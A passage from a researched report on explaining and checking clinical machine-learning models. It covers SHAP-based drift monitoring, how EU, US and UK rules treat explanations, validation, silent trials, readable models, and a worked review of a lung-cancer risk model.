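Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested whether a hospital could use SHAP to detect that its patients had changed. They trained a boosted-tree model to predict whether patients would be admitted, using 40,309 visits to the emergency department at Southampton General Hospital in England. Its AUC was 0.856 on later pre-pandemic visits and 0.826 on 4,726 visits during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

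The researchers calculated each input's share of the total attribution for every visit, ignoring plus and minus signs. For example, attributions of +0.10, −0.06 and +0.04 give shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. They then averaged the shares for each week. They used shares because the proportion of patients admitted rose during the pandemic, which increased the size of SHAP values generally.

Around the start of the pandemic, breathing rate and how the patient had arrived took larger shares, while the recorded complaint took a smaller one. These changes made sense because fewer people walked in with minor injuries, and staff, who at first had no code for COVID-19, more often recorded vague complaints such as "unwell adult". The shares were already changing in the first few weeks, when the AUC had not fallen significantly, so a hospital watching them could have had an early warning.

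The same charts also show what would have been a false alarm about the model. The share for breathing rate rose in December 2019, possibly because of flu, while the model's AUC remained stable. Simpler statistics, such as the number of patients walking in and the proportion with recorded vital signs, also changed sharply when the pandemic began. Duckworth and colleagues argue that SHAP is more informative because it shows how much each change affects the model. That is plausible, but they did not compare the two approaches as alarms or set a level at which staff should act. They analysed past records, and no hospital was using the method at the time.

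SHAP also can't detect a change in outcomes if the patients stay the same. Suppose the hospital opens a short-stay ward and begins admitting people it used to send home. The model gives the same predictions for the same reasons, so the SHAP shares don't change, but more of the predictions are wrong. Staff would have to compare predictions with outcomes to notice the errors. This is easy for admissions, which are usually known within hours. SHAP monitoring is more useful when the outcome takes years to appear, as with a ten-year risk of stroke.

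The hospital comparison by Chapagai and colleagues shows why a change in explanations is hard to interpret. When they moved one of their X-ray models from its original hospital to Hanoi, its heatmaps became less concentrated on the chest for four of ten findings, but its average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, perhaps because the labels in Hanoi were more accurate. The model had a more serious problem at Stanford, where its sensitivity to fluid in the lung tissue fell from 42% to less than 1%. It still ranked patients fairly well there, with an AUC of 0.83, but the threshold from the original hospital was wrong for Stanford. Finding the problem required local patients' correct diagnoses, not heatmaps, and the remedy was to choose a new threshold using those patients.

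Research on this kind of monitoring has moved slowly. In July 2026, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reported that there was little research on how changes over time affect models that predict admission from emergency triage data.

### The missing failures

Case reports can show that explanations sometimes help auditors find real faults, but not how often, because failures are less likely to be published. Teams can publish a paper when they discover a hospital marker in a heatmap, but they usually have nothing to publish when they look at 200 heatmaps, see nothing odd and release the model, even if it later turns out to be faulty.

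The published cases do not show how often explanations reveal faults in models, because nobody knows how many searches failed. For example, 20 faults found with explanations would mean a sensitivity of 80% if auditors had examined 25 faulty models, but 4% if they had examined 500. DeGrave and colleagues write that attempts to apply explainable AI "often miss severe faults", but they do not estimate how often.

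The faults in the published cases may also have been unusually easy to find. The COVID-19 models were trained on data in which hospital and diagnosis were almost perfectly linked, and the researchers had seen the models fail before they searched for a cause. An auditor has less reason to keep looking for faults when a model performs well everywhere.

Publication bias affects performance tests too, since a famous product's failure attracts more attention than its success. But a performance test produces a number whether the result is good or bad, and researchers also published favourable results for Epic's second version. Developers could make explanation audits more comparable by registering each one before they start and reporting it even if they find nothing. Researchers could then follow the models that passed and count how many later proved faulty.

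## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

None of the main rules for clinical software in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires developers to use SHAP, LIME or any other named explanation method. The rules mostly require information about the model as a whole. A few also call for a reason for an individual result that a clinician or patient can follow, but they contain almost nothing about checking whether that reason is accurate.

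### The EU AI Act

The strictest duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High-Risk*, these include AI that is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, provided the device needs an outside assessment under EU device rules. Most software for diagnosis or treatment does.

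*Article 13* of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospitals that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

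A developer whose sepsis model has no explanation feature therefore seems to have nothing to declare under that item. The general duty still applies, and the developer could try to meet it with well-calibrated risk estimates and a clear account of where the model fails, or with a SHAP chart. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, presents explainability techniques as a direct way to supply what Article 13 requires. It is hard to say how much transparency is enough, because the technical standards that should settle the question are late.

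Article 14 of the European Commission's text covers human oversight. The developer must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or stop it. These people must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", which allows for explanation tools but doesn't require them.

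The same article requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the law's term for over-reliance. This is a weak requirement, since a doctor can know about over-reliance and still follow a wrong prediction. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should instead regulate the risk of bias itself. They suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI. This would help because the requirement for interpretation tools can conflict with the requirement for awareness of over-reliance. A written rationale seems to be an interpretation tool, but in the experiment with medical students, rationales made wrong advice more harmful.

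#### When the duties start

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, and this deadline may affect some public hospitals.

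The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. The amendment requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product laws give equal protection, so that it can limit overlapping parts of the AI Act. Articles 13 and 14 are among the provisions it may limit. The device industry had wanted more, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) objects that industrial AI received an exemption and medical devices did not.

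#### The patient's right to an explanation

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The hospital or other deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

This right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which does not include medical devices as a category. A patient could not rely on it to ask about an ordinary cancer risk score. Annex III does include emergency triage systems and systems that decide eligibility for public healthcare. The rules that class these uses as high-risk start to apply on 2 December 2027, so the right probably has little effect before then.

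Suppose triage software gives a patient low priority and a nurse confirms it. If asked for an explanation, the hospital could say that the software suggested the priority and the nurse agreed because the patient's pulse and breathing were normal. This explains the decision without describing how the model calculated its score. A SHAP chart would show how much each input contributed to the score, but not the nurse's part in the decision.

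Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide a similar right. The research programme AlgoSoc takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which includes a right to an explanation of automated decisions. That right may not apply when a doctor makes the final decision.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a product at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out the four criteria that the software must meet:

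1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or a single blood test result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

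For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of validation studies. The FDA also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs. Developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

In one of its examples, the FDA comes close to asking for feature attributions. The software reads a patient's record after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and gives summary performance figures. It still fails the fourth criterion, partly because clinicians can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation. The developer also hasn't properly disclosed the inputs or shown that the test data were independent of the training data.

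In other examples, software passes by showing how a patient's details match a clinical guideline, or which published studies involved the most similar patients. A black-box model can't do this because it has no guideline or study to cite. The FDA's advice therefore gives developers of such models a reason to add something like SHAP, even though it doesn't mention SHAP.

Because a post hoc explanation can help a product avoid FDA review, it may replace an outside check instead of adding to one. Under the law, avoiding review depends partly on what the developer intends the explanation to do. The FDA says only that "in some cases" developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation in practice. A chart that looked convincing but described the model badly could pass unless someone tested it.

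The exclusion is narrower than this may suggest. Any model that reads X-rays is a device, whatever explanation comes with it. So is software that detects sepsis and alerts staff, because the FDA thinks a clinician who must act immediately is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart failure, provided it meets the other criteria. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, it would be a device. Models that use tabular data for less urgent decisions are therefore the most likely to go without FDA review because they provide an explanation.

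The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the rule about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical change. The FDA still has not defined how urgent a decision must be to fall under the rule. Several of the experiments also showed that extra time does not guarantee a good review.

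### Model cards in health records

Separate American rules cover software for electronic health records, which the federal health IT office, ONC, certifies. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products. A rule that took effect in February 2024 required developers to give users a standard set of facts about each predictive tool, such as its purpose, inputs and performance. The California Attorney General (2026) compares these "model cards" to nutrition labels. The cards describe the model in general and do not explain individual predictions.

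In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC then proposed to "fully remove" the model-card requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the requirements would end on the day ONC published the final rule.

ONC has now issued that rule. In its summary, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, ONC confirms that it has removed and revised certification requirements but does not mention model cards. A hospital would have to check the list of remaining criteria to know whether its vendor must still provide a model card.

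A busy doctor is unlikely to read a model card, so the complaint about clinical utility has some force, but a card can still help whoever buys the software. A hospital that learns a vendor tested its model only on patients under 65 has a good reason to test it on older patients. The complaint applies at least as strongly to attribution charts, which also rarely have evidence of clinical benefit.

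### Joint principles and the UK's AI Airlock

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published non-binding joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators advise developers to consider who needs information, why they need it, what kind they need, and where and when to provide it. This information includes the model's logic when it is available, so a black-box model does not automatically fall short.

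The MHRA has since examined explanations in more detail through its AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on problems that existing rules handle badly. In March 2025 it held a workshop with clinicians, developers, academics and other regulators. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports the discussion but is explicitly not formal policy.

The participants wanted different explanations for different people. Regulators need to know how a model behaves overall, clinicians need the reason for one prediction, and most patients want a plain account of how a decision about them was made. Too much detail could confuse users, while too little could lead them to trust the system blindly. The participants suggested a short summary with further detail for those who want it, and a standard template for written statements about how a system works.

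The report also lists three problems the MHRA identified in earlier work. Explanation methods often add another layer to interpret without showing how the model works. Many explanations are too unclear or contain too little detail to be useful. The belief that interpretable models must be less accurate is, in the MHRA's words, "a myth".

Even so, the report suggests that SHAP can help developers check that a model works correctly and can reassure regulators that decisions rest on "real data rather than guesses". The second claim goes too far, because a model that relied on a hospital's scanner code would also be using real data, and its SHAP chart could look sensible for many patients. The workshop's advice to test explanation tools carefully with their users is sounder.

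A British standard that the report cites, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, recommends that explanations include the weight of each input where possible. If a system is too opaque for a full explanation, the standard says the developer should justify this and take other steps to reduce the risk. This is the closest the British material comes to recommending feature attributions, and it still lets developers omit them in some cases.

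### What TRIPOD+AI and FUTURE-AI ask authors to report

TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models. Authors should report where their data came from, how they built the model, and how they measured discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) note in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* that the checklist concentrates on complete reporting and not on how to produce or check explanations.

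Under its item on class imbalance, researchers who rebalance their data should say why and how, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care, where 7.9% of 52,554 patients were infected. The model's developers undersampled the uninfected patients. Undersampling to equal numbers would normally leave a calibration intercept of about −2.5, but the model's intercept was close to zero. The developers may have corrected the predicted risks, or they may have tested the model on balanced data, in which case the good calibration would not carry over to real patients. Readers could tell which from a paper that followed the checklist.

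Zhang and colleagues propose adding checks on the explanations. Developers would repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data and reconsider the model if the ranking of the top inputs kept changing. They would also reject a model whose main inputs had no plausible causal link to the disease.

The first check measures stability, and a stable explanation can still be wrong. The second could do harm because it might reject the simulated kidney disease model because of the insulin prescription, even though the model was sound for hospital patients. It would also pass a model that had learned from missing lactate tests.

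FUTURE-AI, a guideline that an international group of experts published in the *BMJ* in 2025, covers the whole life of a medical AI tool. It advises developers to ask users whether they need explanations and what kind, and then to evaluate the explanations for correctness and for their effect on users. This is much closer to a real test of explanations than anything in the laws, but the guideline is voluntary.

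### Legal transparency and tested explanations

The table compares what each text asks for:

| Rule or guideline | Information about the model | Reason in one case | Evidence that the explanation is faithful or exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes | Only where applicable | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, mainly its limits | Interpretation tools, if available | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Its role in the decision | Yes, for the person affected | No |
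| FDA, fourth criterion | Yes | Yes | Usability tests in some cases |
| Joint principles | Yes | The model's logic, when available | No |
| US model cards | Yes | No | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | No | No |
| FUTURE-AI | Yes | If users need it | Yes |

The first column is mostly useful to people who check a model before releasing or buying it. They can use accuracy figures and a description of the training data to decide where to look for faults, with or without SHAP. The second column is useful to the clinician with one patient, and the FDA asks for the most here. Under Article 14, overseers should notice unexpected performance after release, but no text in the table includes an instruction for hospitals to track attributions over time.

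A developer can meet most of these demands by supplying documents, but showing that an explanation works takes an experiment, which may find that it doesn't. For example, the developer of the biased pneumonia model in the Michigan trial could have supplied instructions, accuracy figures and a heatmap for every patient, and the model would still have made clinicians less accurate.

Regulators could close part of this gap with a kind of evidence they already ask for. They expect makers of diagnostic tests to report sensitivity and specificity, and they could expect the same from developers who present an explanation as a safeguard. Developers would measure both figures on copies of the model with and without deliberately added faults. For bedside use, the FDA could build on the usability tests it already mentions, provided those tests include wrong recommendations and a comparison group.

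## Other ways to check a clinical model

Most other checks compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients. A more radical option is to replace the black box with a model that people can read. Each of these approaches can be judged the same way as SHAP and LIME, by which faults it catches, which it misses and what it requires.

### Testing on other patients

External validation tests a finished model on patients from sites that supplied none of the training data. It catches faults that come from one hospital's equipment or habits. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of 13 studies, includes a model whose AUC was 0.911 at the site where it was developed and 0.760 to 0.865 at four other sites. Only two of the 13 studies reported calibration, and one of those two models overestimated risk.

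Many developers skip external validation. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, 27 of 75 studies of sepsis models reported it, and three had prospective evidence. Other developers test on too few patients. In *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.65 at a second hospital, but only 29 patients there had the outcome. A rough 95% interval for the 0.65 is 0.53 to 0.77, which includes 0.73, so the model may not have performed worse there.

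External validation misses any fault that both datasets share. Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two inputs from their heart-attack models, a chest CT scan and an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease. This lowered the AUC from about 0.89 to 0.84. When they applied the reduced models to 430,755 people from the next year's survey, the AUC fell by less than 0.002. A model that still used the angina question would probably have passed this test too, because the response to that question reveals the outcome in every year's survey.

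Local validation tests a model on the hospital's own patients and can expose problems that tests at other hospitals would miss. The second version of Epic's sepsis model can't produce a reliable score in the first hour until the laboratory returns a blood count. Wong and colleagues found that 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan met the criteria for sepsis during that gap, compared with 10% at Emory. An attribution chart could not have shown this, because there was no prediction to explain.

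### Error rates by group and over time

Comparing error rates between groups requires only outcomes and a record of each patient's group. At one screening threshold, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' readable model detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but 75.4% of women's. XGBoost had almost the same gap, so opacity was not the cause. Using separate thresholds for men and women cut the average gap from about 13 percentage points to about one in both models. Removing sex from the readable model's inputs still left a gap of four points, because other inputs carry some of the same information.

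The repair lowered specificity from 68% to 66%. It also widened the gap between the sexes in how often a flagged person had really had a heart attack, from 3.8 points to 7.0. A hospital has to decide whether this inequality is worse than the one the repair addressed. Group comparisons also miss groups that nobody recorded, and they are unreliable for groups with few cases.

Calibration needs repeated checks, because it can deteriorate while the AUC looks fine. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 in a good model and lower when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. These are the results for a model that predicts sepsis:

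| Period | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| First six months | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Later | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Staff who watched only the AUC would have noticed almost nothing for six months. The slope fell most when more inputs were missing or late, and was only weakly related to changes in patients' age and sex. This is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, while outcomes for one of the models took up to eight weeks to appear. Such counts might largely replace the weekly SHAP averages that Duckworth and colleagues proposed, though Kopanitsa did not compare the two and reports only correlations.

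### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see its predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The Toronto model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images and 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

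The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and had more problems on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images raised the AUC to 0.84, and a retrained model reached 0.92 in a second silent trial. The software produced heatmaps, but the team found the fault through discussion and trial and error.

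Other hospitals have run similar trials. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month trial with 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, a language-model system did somewhat worse on 884 notes during a three-month silent phase in 2025 than on older records.

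*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends using the silent phase to measure calibration, performance by group and the number of alerts staff would receive. This adds some months of delay and requires connecting the model to live records. A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the predictions, so it can't detect over-reliance. Detecting over-reliance requires a trial in which clinicians see the output, and *AI as an intervention* notes that such trials are expensive.

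Silent trials could also test explanations without risk to patients. A model in Amsterdam, described in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction*, runs silently every morning and stores the five inputs that most influenced each prediction. Before the outcomes are known, clinicians could mark the explanations that look wrong. Researchers could then check whether the predictions with marked explanations failed more often than the rest.

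### Models that are readable by design

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) summarises her argument that post hoc methods may misdescribe how a model reaches its predictions, so a readable model is often the better choice for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data. A readable model can be inspected directly, so there is no separate explanation to check for faithfulness.

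The leading example is the explainable boosting machine from Microsoft Research, a generalised additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the model's explanation of a single prediction is exact, because it lists the contributions the model adds up to make that prediction. Users don't have to choose a kernel width or background group.

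People often assume that readable models are less accurate. Recent results on clinical tables give little support for this:

- In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' comparison, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.843, and the best of its nine rivals had 0.844. It scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that rival took 19 minutes.
- In *Interpretable four-factor day-1 nomogram for predicting sepsis-associated encephalopathy in septic ICU patients*, a logistic regression with four inputs and XGBoost both had an AUC of 0.74, and XGBoost was worse calibrated.
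- In *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data*, machine learning models did about as well as regression on 4,878 later intensive-care patients.

A readable model may still perform worse than a black box on a new data set. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but the ranking was less predictable for classification, which includes most clinical risk models, so a developer should try several methods.

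Some developers choose a black box even when they have a good interpretable model. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, a regression that drops weak inputs performed about as well as XGBoost. The developers chose XGBoost, partly because SHAP could explain its individual predictions. A better reason was that they also wanted a model that could handle missing values and interactions.

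#### How a readable model can mislead

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warn that additive models with very different curves can make nearly the same predictions when their inputs are related. Suppose a nurse takes two blood pressure readings a minute apart, and they are almost always equal. One model adds 1 point to the risk score for every 10 mmHg in the first reading and ignores the second. Another adds 3 points for every 10 mmHg in the first reading and subtracts 2 for every 10 mmHg in the second. The two models agree about nearly every patient, but someone reading the latter model would think that a high second reading was protective.

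In a simulation, Zhang, Martinelli and John replaced one of a model's three inputs with a related one. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, but a different input now appeared to matter. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) propose a penalty during training that discourages curves from cancelling each other, and report little loss of accuracy. Zhang, Martinelli and John reply that the curves can still depend on each other in less obvious ways, and would rather give experts several equally good models to compare. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) points out that raw curves can also be visually misleading in models with three or more possible diagnoses.

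This is less serious than an unfaithful SHAP chart, because the curves describe the model correctly and the reader's mistake is to treat them as facts about the disease. But readability doesn't help much in catching a fault that looks sensible. For example, a cardiologist who saw angina near the top of a heart-attack model's list would probably approve of it.

### Withholding predictions and reporting reliability

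If a system could tell which of its predictions were likely to be wrong, it could hide them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians who treated patients with acute respiratory failure on paper. Everyone began with three cases without a model. For the next six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to do harm. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would hide its prediction:

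| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatment but did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed about 11 points higher than without a model. Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support software and by 2 points among those who had, so training might help.

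A real system would probably do worse. The researchers chose which predictions to hide using the patients' known diagnoses, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A hospital would have to rely on the model's uncertainty, which predicted errors only modestly well in the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues.

A system could label doubtful predictions instead of hiding them. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue that doctors mainly need to know how far to rely on each piece of advice. They propose showing calibrated confidence scores, warnings that a patient is unlike those in the training data, and similar past cases. This addresses the clinician's problem better than a list of influential inputs does. However, it is a proposal in a letter, and the experiments give some reasons for caution. In the study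 by Xu and colleagues, similar images made wrong predictions more harmful to lay people. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, probabilities did not protect medical students from persuasive rationales.

Reliability information can also be wrong for the patients who need it most. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested conformal prediction, which gives "yes", "no" or "either" and is designed to include the right answer for 90% of people. It did so overall, but for only 82% of those aged 60 or over. When it gave this group a single answer, that answer was wrong 44% of the time. Calibrating each group separately restored the 90% rate, but the share of older people who got "either" rose from 59% to 71%.

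*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), whose 49 authors include Ghassemi, argues more broadly for verification over explanation. It says that experts should test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify systems on that basis. It accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging but objects to using them to win users' trust. Testing predictions this way works well for deciding whether to release a model, but it helps less at the bedside, because a doctor can't check a ten-year risk of stroke against the outcome before deciding on treatment.

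### A worked review

Suppose a group of general practices wants to use a boosted-tree model that predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer within two years. About 0.6% of eligible patients develop lung cancer in that time. The practices would offer a scan to anyone with a predicted risk of 3% or more. The developer has records of 200,000 patients and has set aside a fifth of them for testing. The results below are invented.

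Reviewers should count the cancers in the test data, a check that explanations don't help with. Only 240 of the 40,000 test patients have cancer. If the model catches 70% of them, the 95% interval is about six points either side. For a minority group with 24 cancers, it is 18 points either side. By a common rule of thumb, reviewers should stop if the test data contain fewer than about 100 cancers. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* had 64 events and could only place the calibration slope between 0.69 and 1.29.

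**Reviewers can check calibration at the true prevalence.** The predicted risks should average 0.6%. If they average 20%, they add up to 8,000 expected cancers instead of 240, probably because the developer balanced the training data and did not correct the risks. The developer can correct them, but reviewers should then check calibration among patients near the threshold. If 2,000 of these patients have predicted risks averaging 3%, about 60 should have cancer. If only 30 do, the model should not be deployed until the developer fixes it.

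The reviewers also need to count the scans, and SHAP can't help with this question or the previous one. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, the model flags 144 patients with cancer and 1,988 without. That means 2,132 scans, or about 15 for each cancer found, and the practices should stop if they can't provide that many.

The developer **retrains the model on several samples**, fitting 25 more models to random resamples of the training data, and explains each model's predictions for the same 1,000 patients. Rerunning SHAP on one unchanged model shows how much of the variation in explanations is noise from SHAP itself. If the predictions vary so much that many patients would get a scan under one model but not another, deployment should stop. Averaging the models may solve the problem. If the predictions are steady and only the SHAP rankings vary, deployment can go ahead, but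 nobody should show clinicians a precise ranking. In that case, the explanations show which inputs can substitute for each other, information that performance figures don't provide.

**Inspecting implausible curves.** Clinicians look at partial dependence and ICE plots for every input. Suppose the predicted risk is much lower for patients with no recorded body mass index. If this pattern appears only in the installed model, it is probably an accident of training, and the developer should retrain. In this example, it appears in all 26 models, so it comes from the data, perhaps because doctors are more likely to weigh patients who worry them. Explanations add most in cases like this, because few reviewers would have thought to test for a missing weight. An odd curve alone should not stop deployment, as the kidney disease simulation showed.

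**Reviewers can test the suspect input directly.** They delete the body mass index of the 2,132 flagged patients and run the model again. If 700 of them fall below the threshold, a practice that stopped weighing people could lose a third of its referrals. The developer then retrains the model without any information about which values are missing. The practices can use the new version if the AUC falls only from 0.78 to 0.77. A fall to 0.70 would mean that much of the performance came from doctors' habits, and deployment should stop.

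The reviewers should also question the inputs that look sensible, and ask when each was recorded. For example, if a doctor ordered a chest scan because they already suspected cancer, the curve for that input would still look plausible.

The practices can validate the model on their own past records. With 50,000 eligible patients, two years of records should include about 300 cancers, enough to check calibration and compare sensitivity between men and women. A three-month silent trial would include only about 38 cancers, too few to measure sensitivity well, but it would show whether inputs arrive on time and how many patients the model flags each week. Poor calibration, a large sensitivity gap between men and women, or an unmanageable number of alerts would stop deployment.

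If the model fails locally, explanations can help reviewers find out why. Suppose smoking accounts for 25% of total attribution in the developer's data but 5% in the practices' data. The reviewers would check the smoking records first, and might find that the local software lists former smokers as never having smoked.
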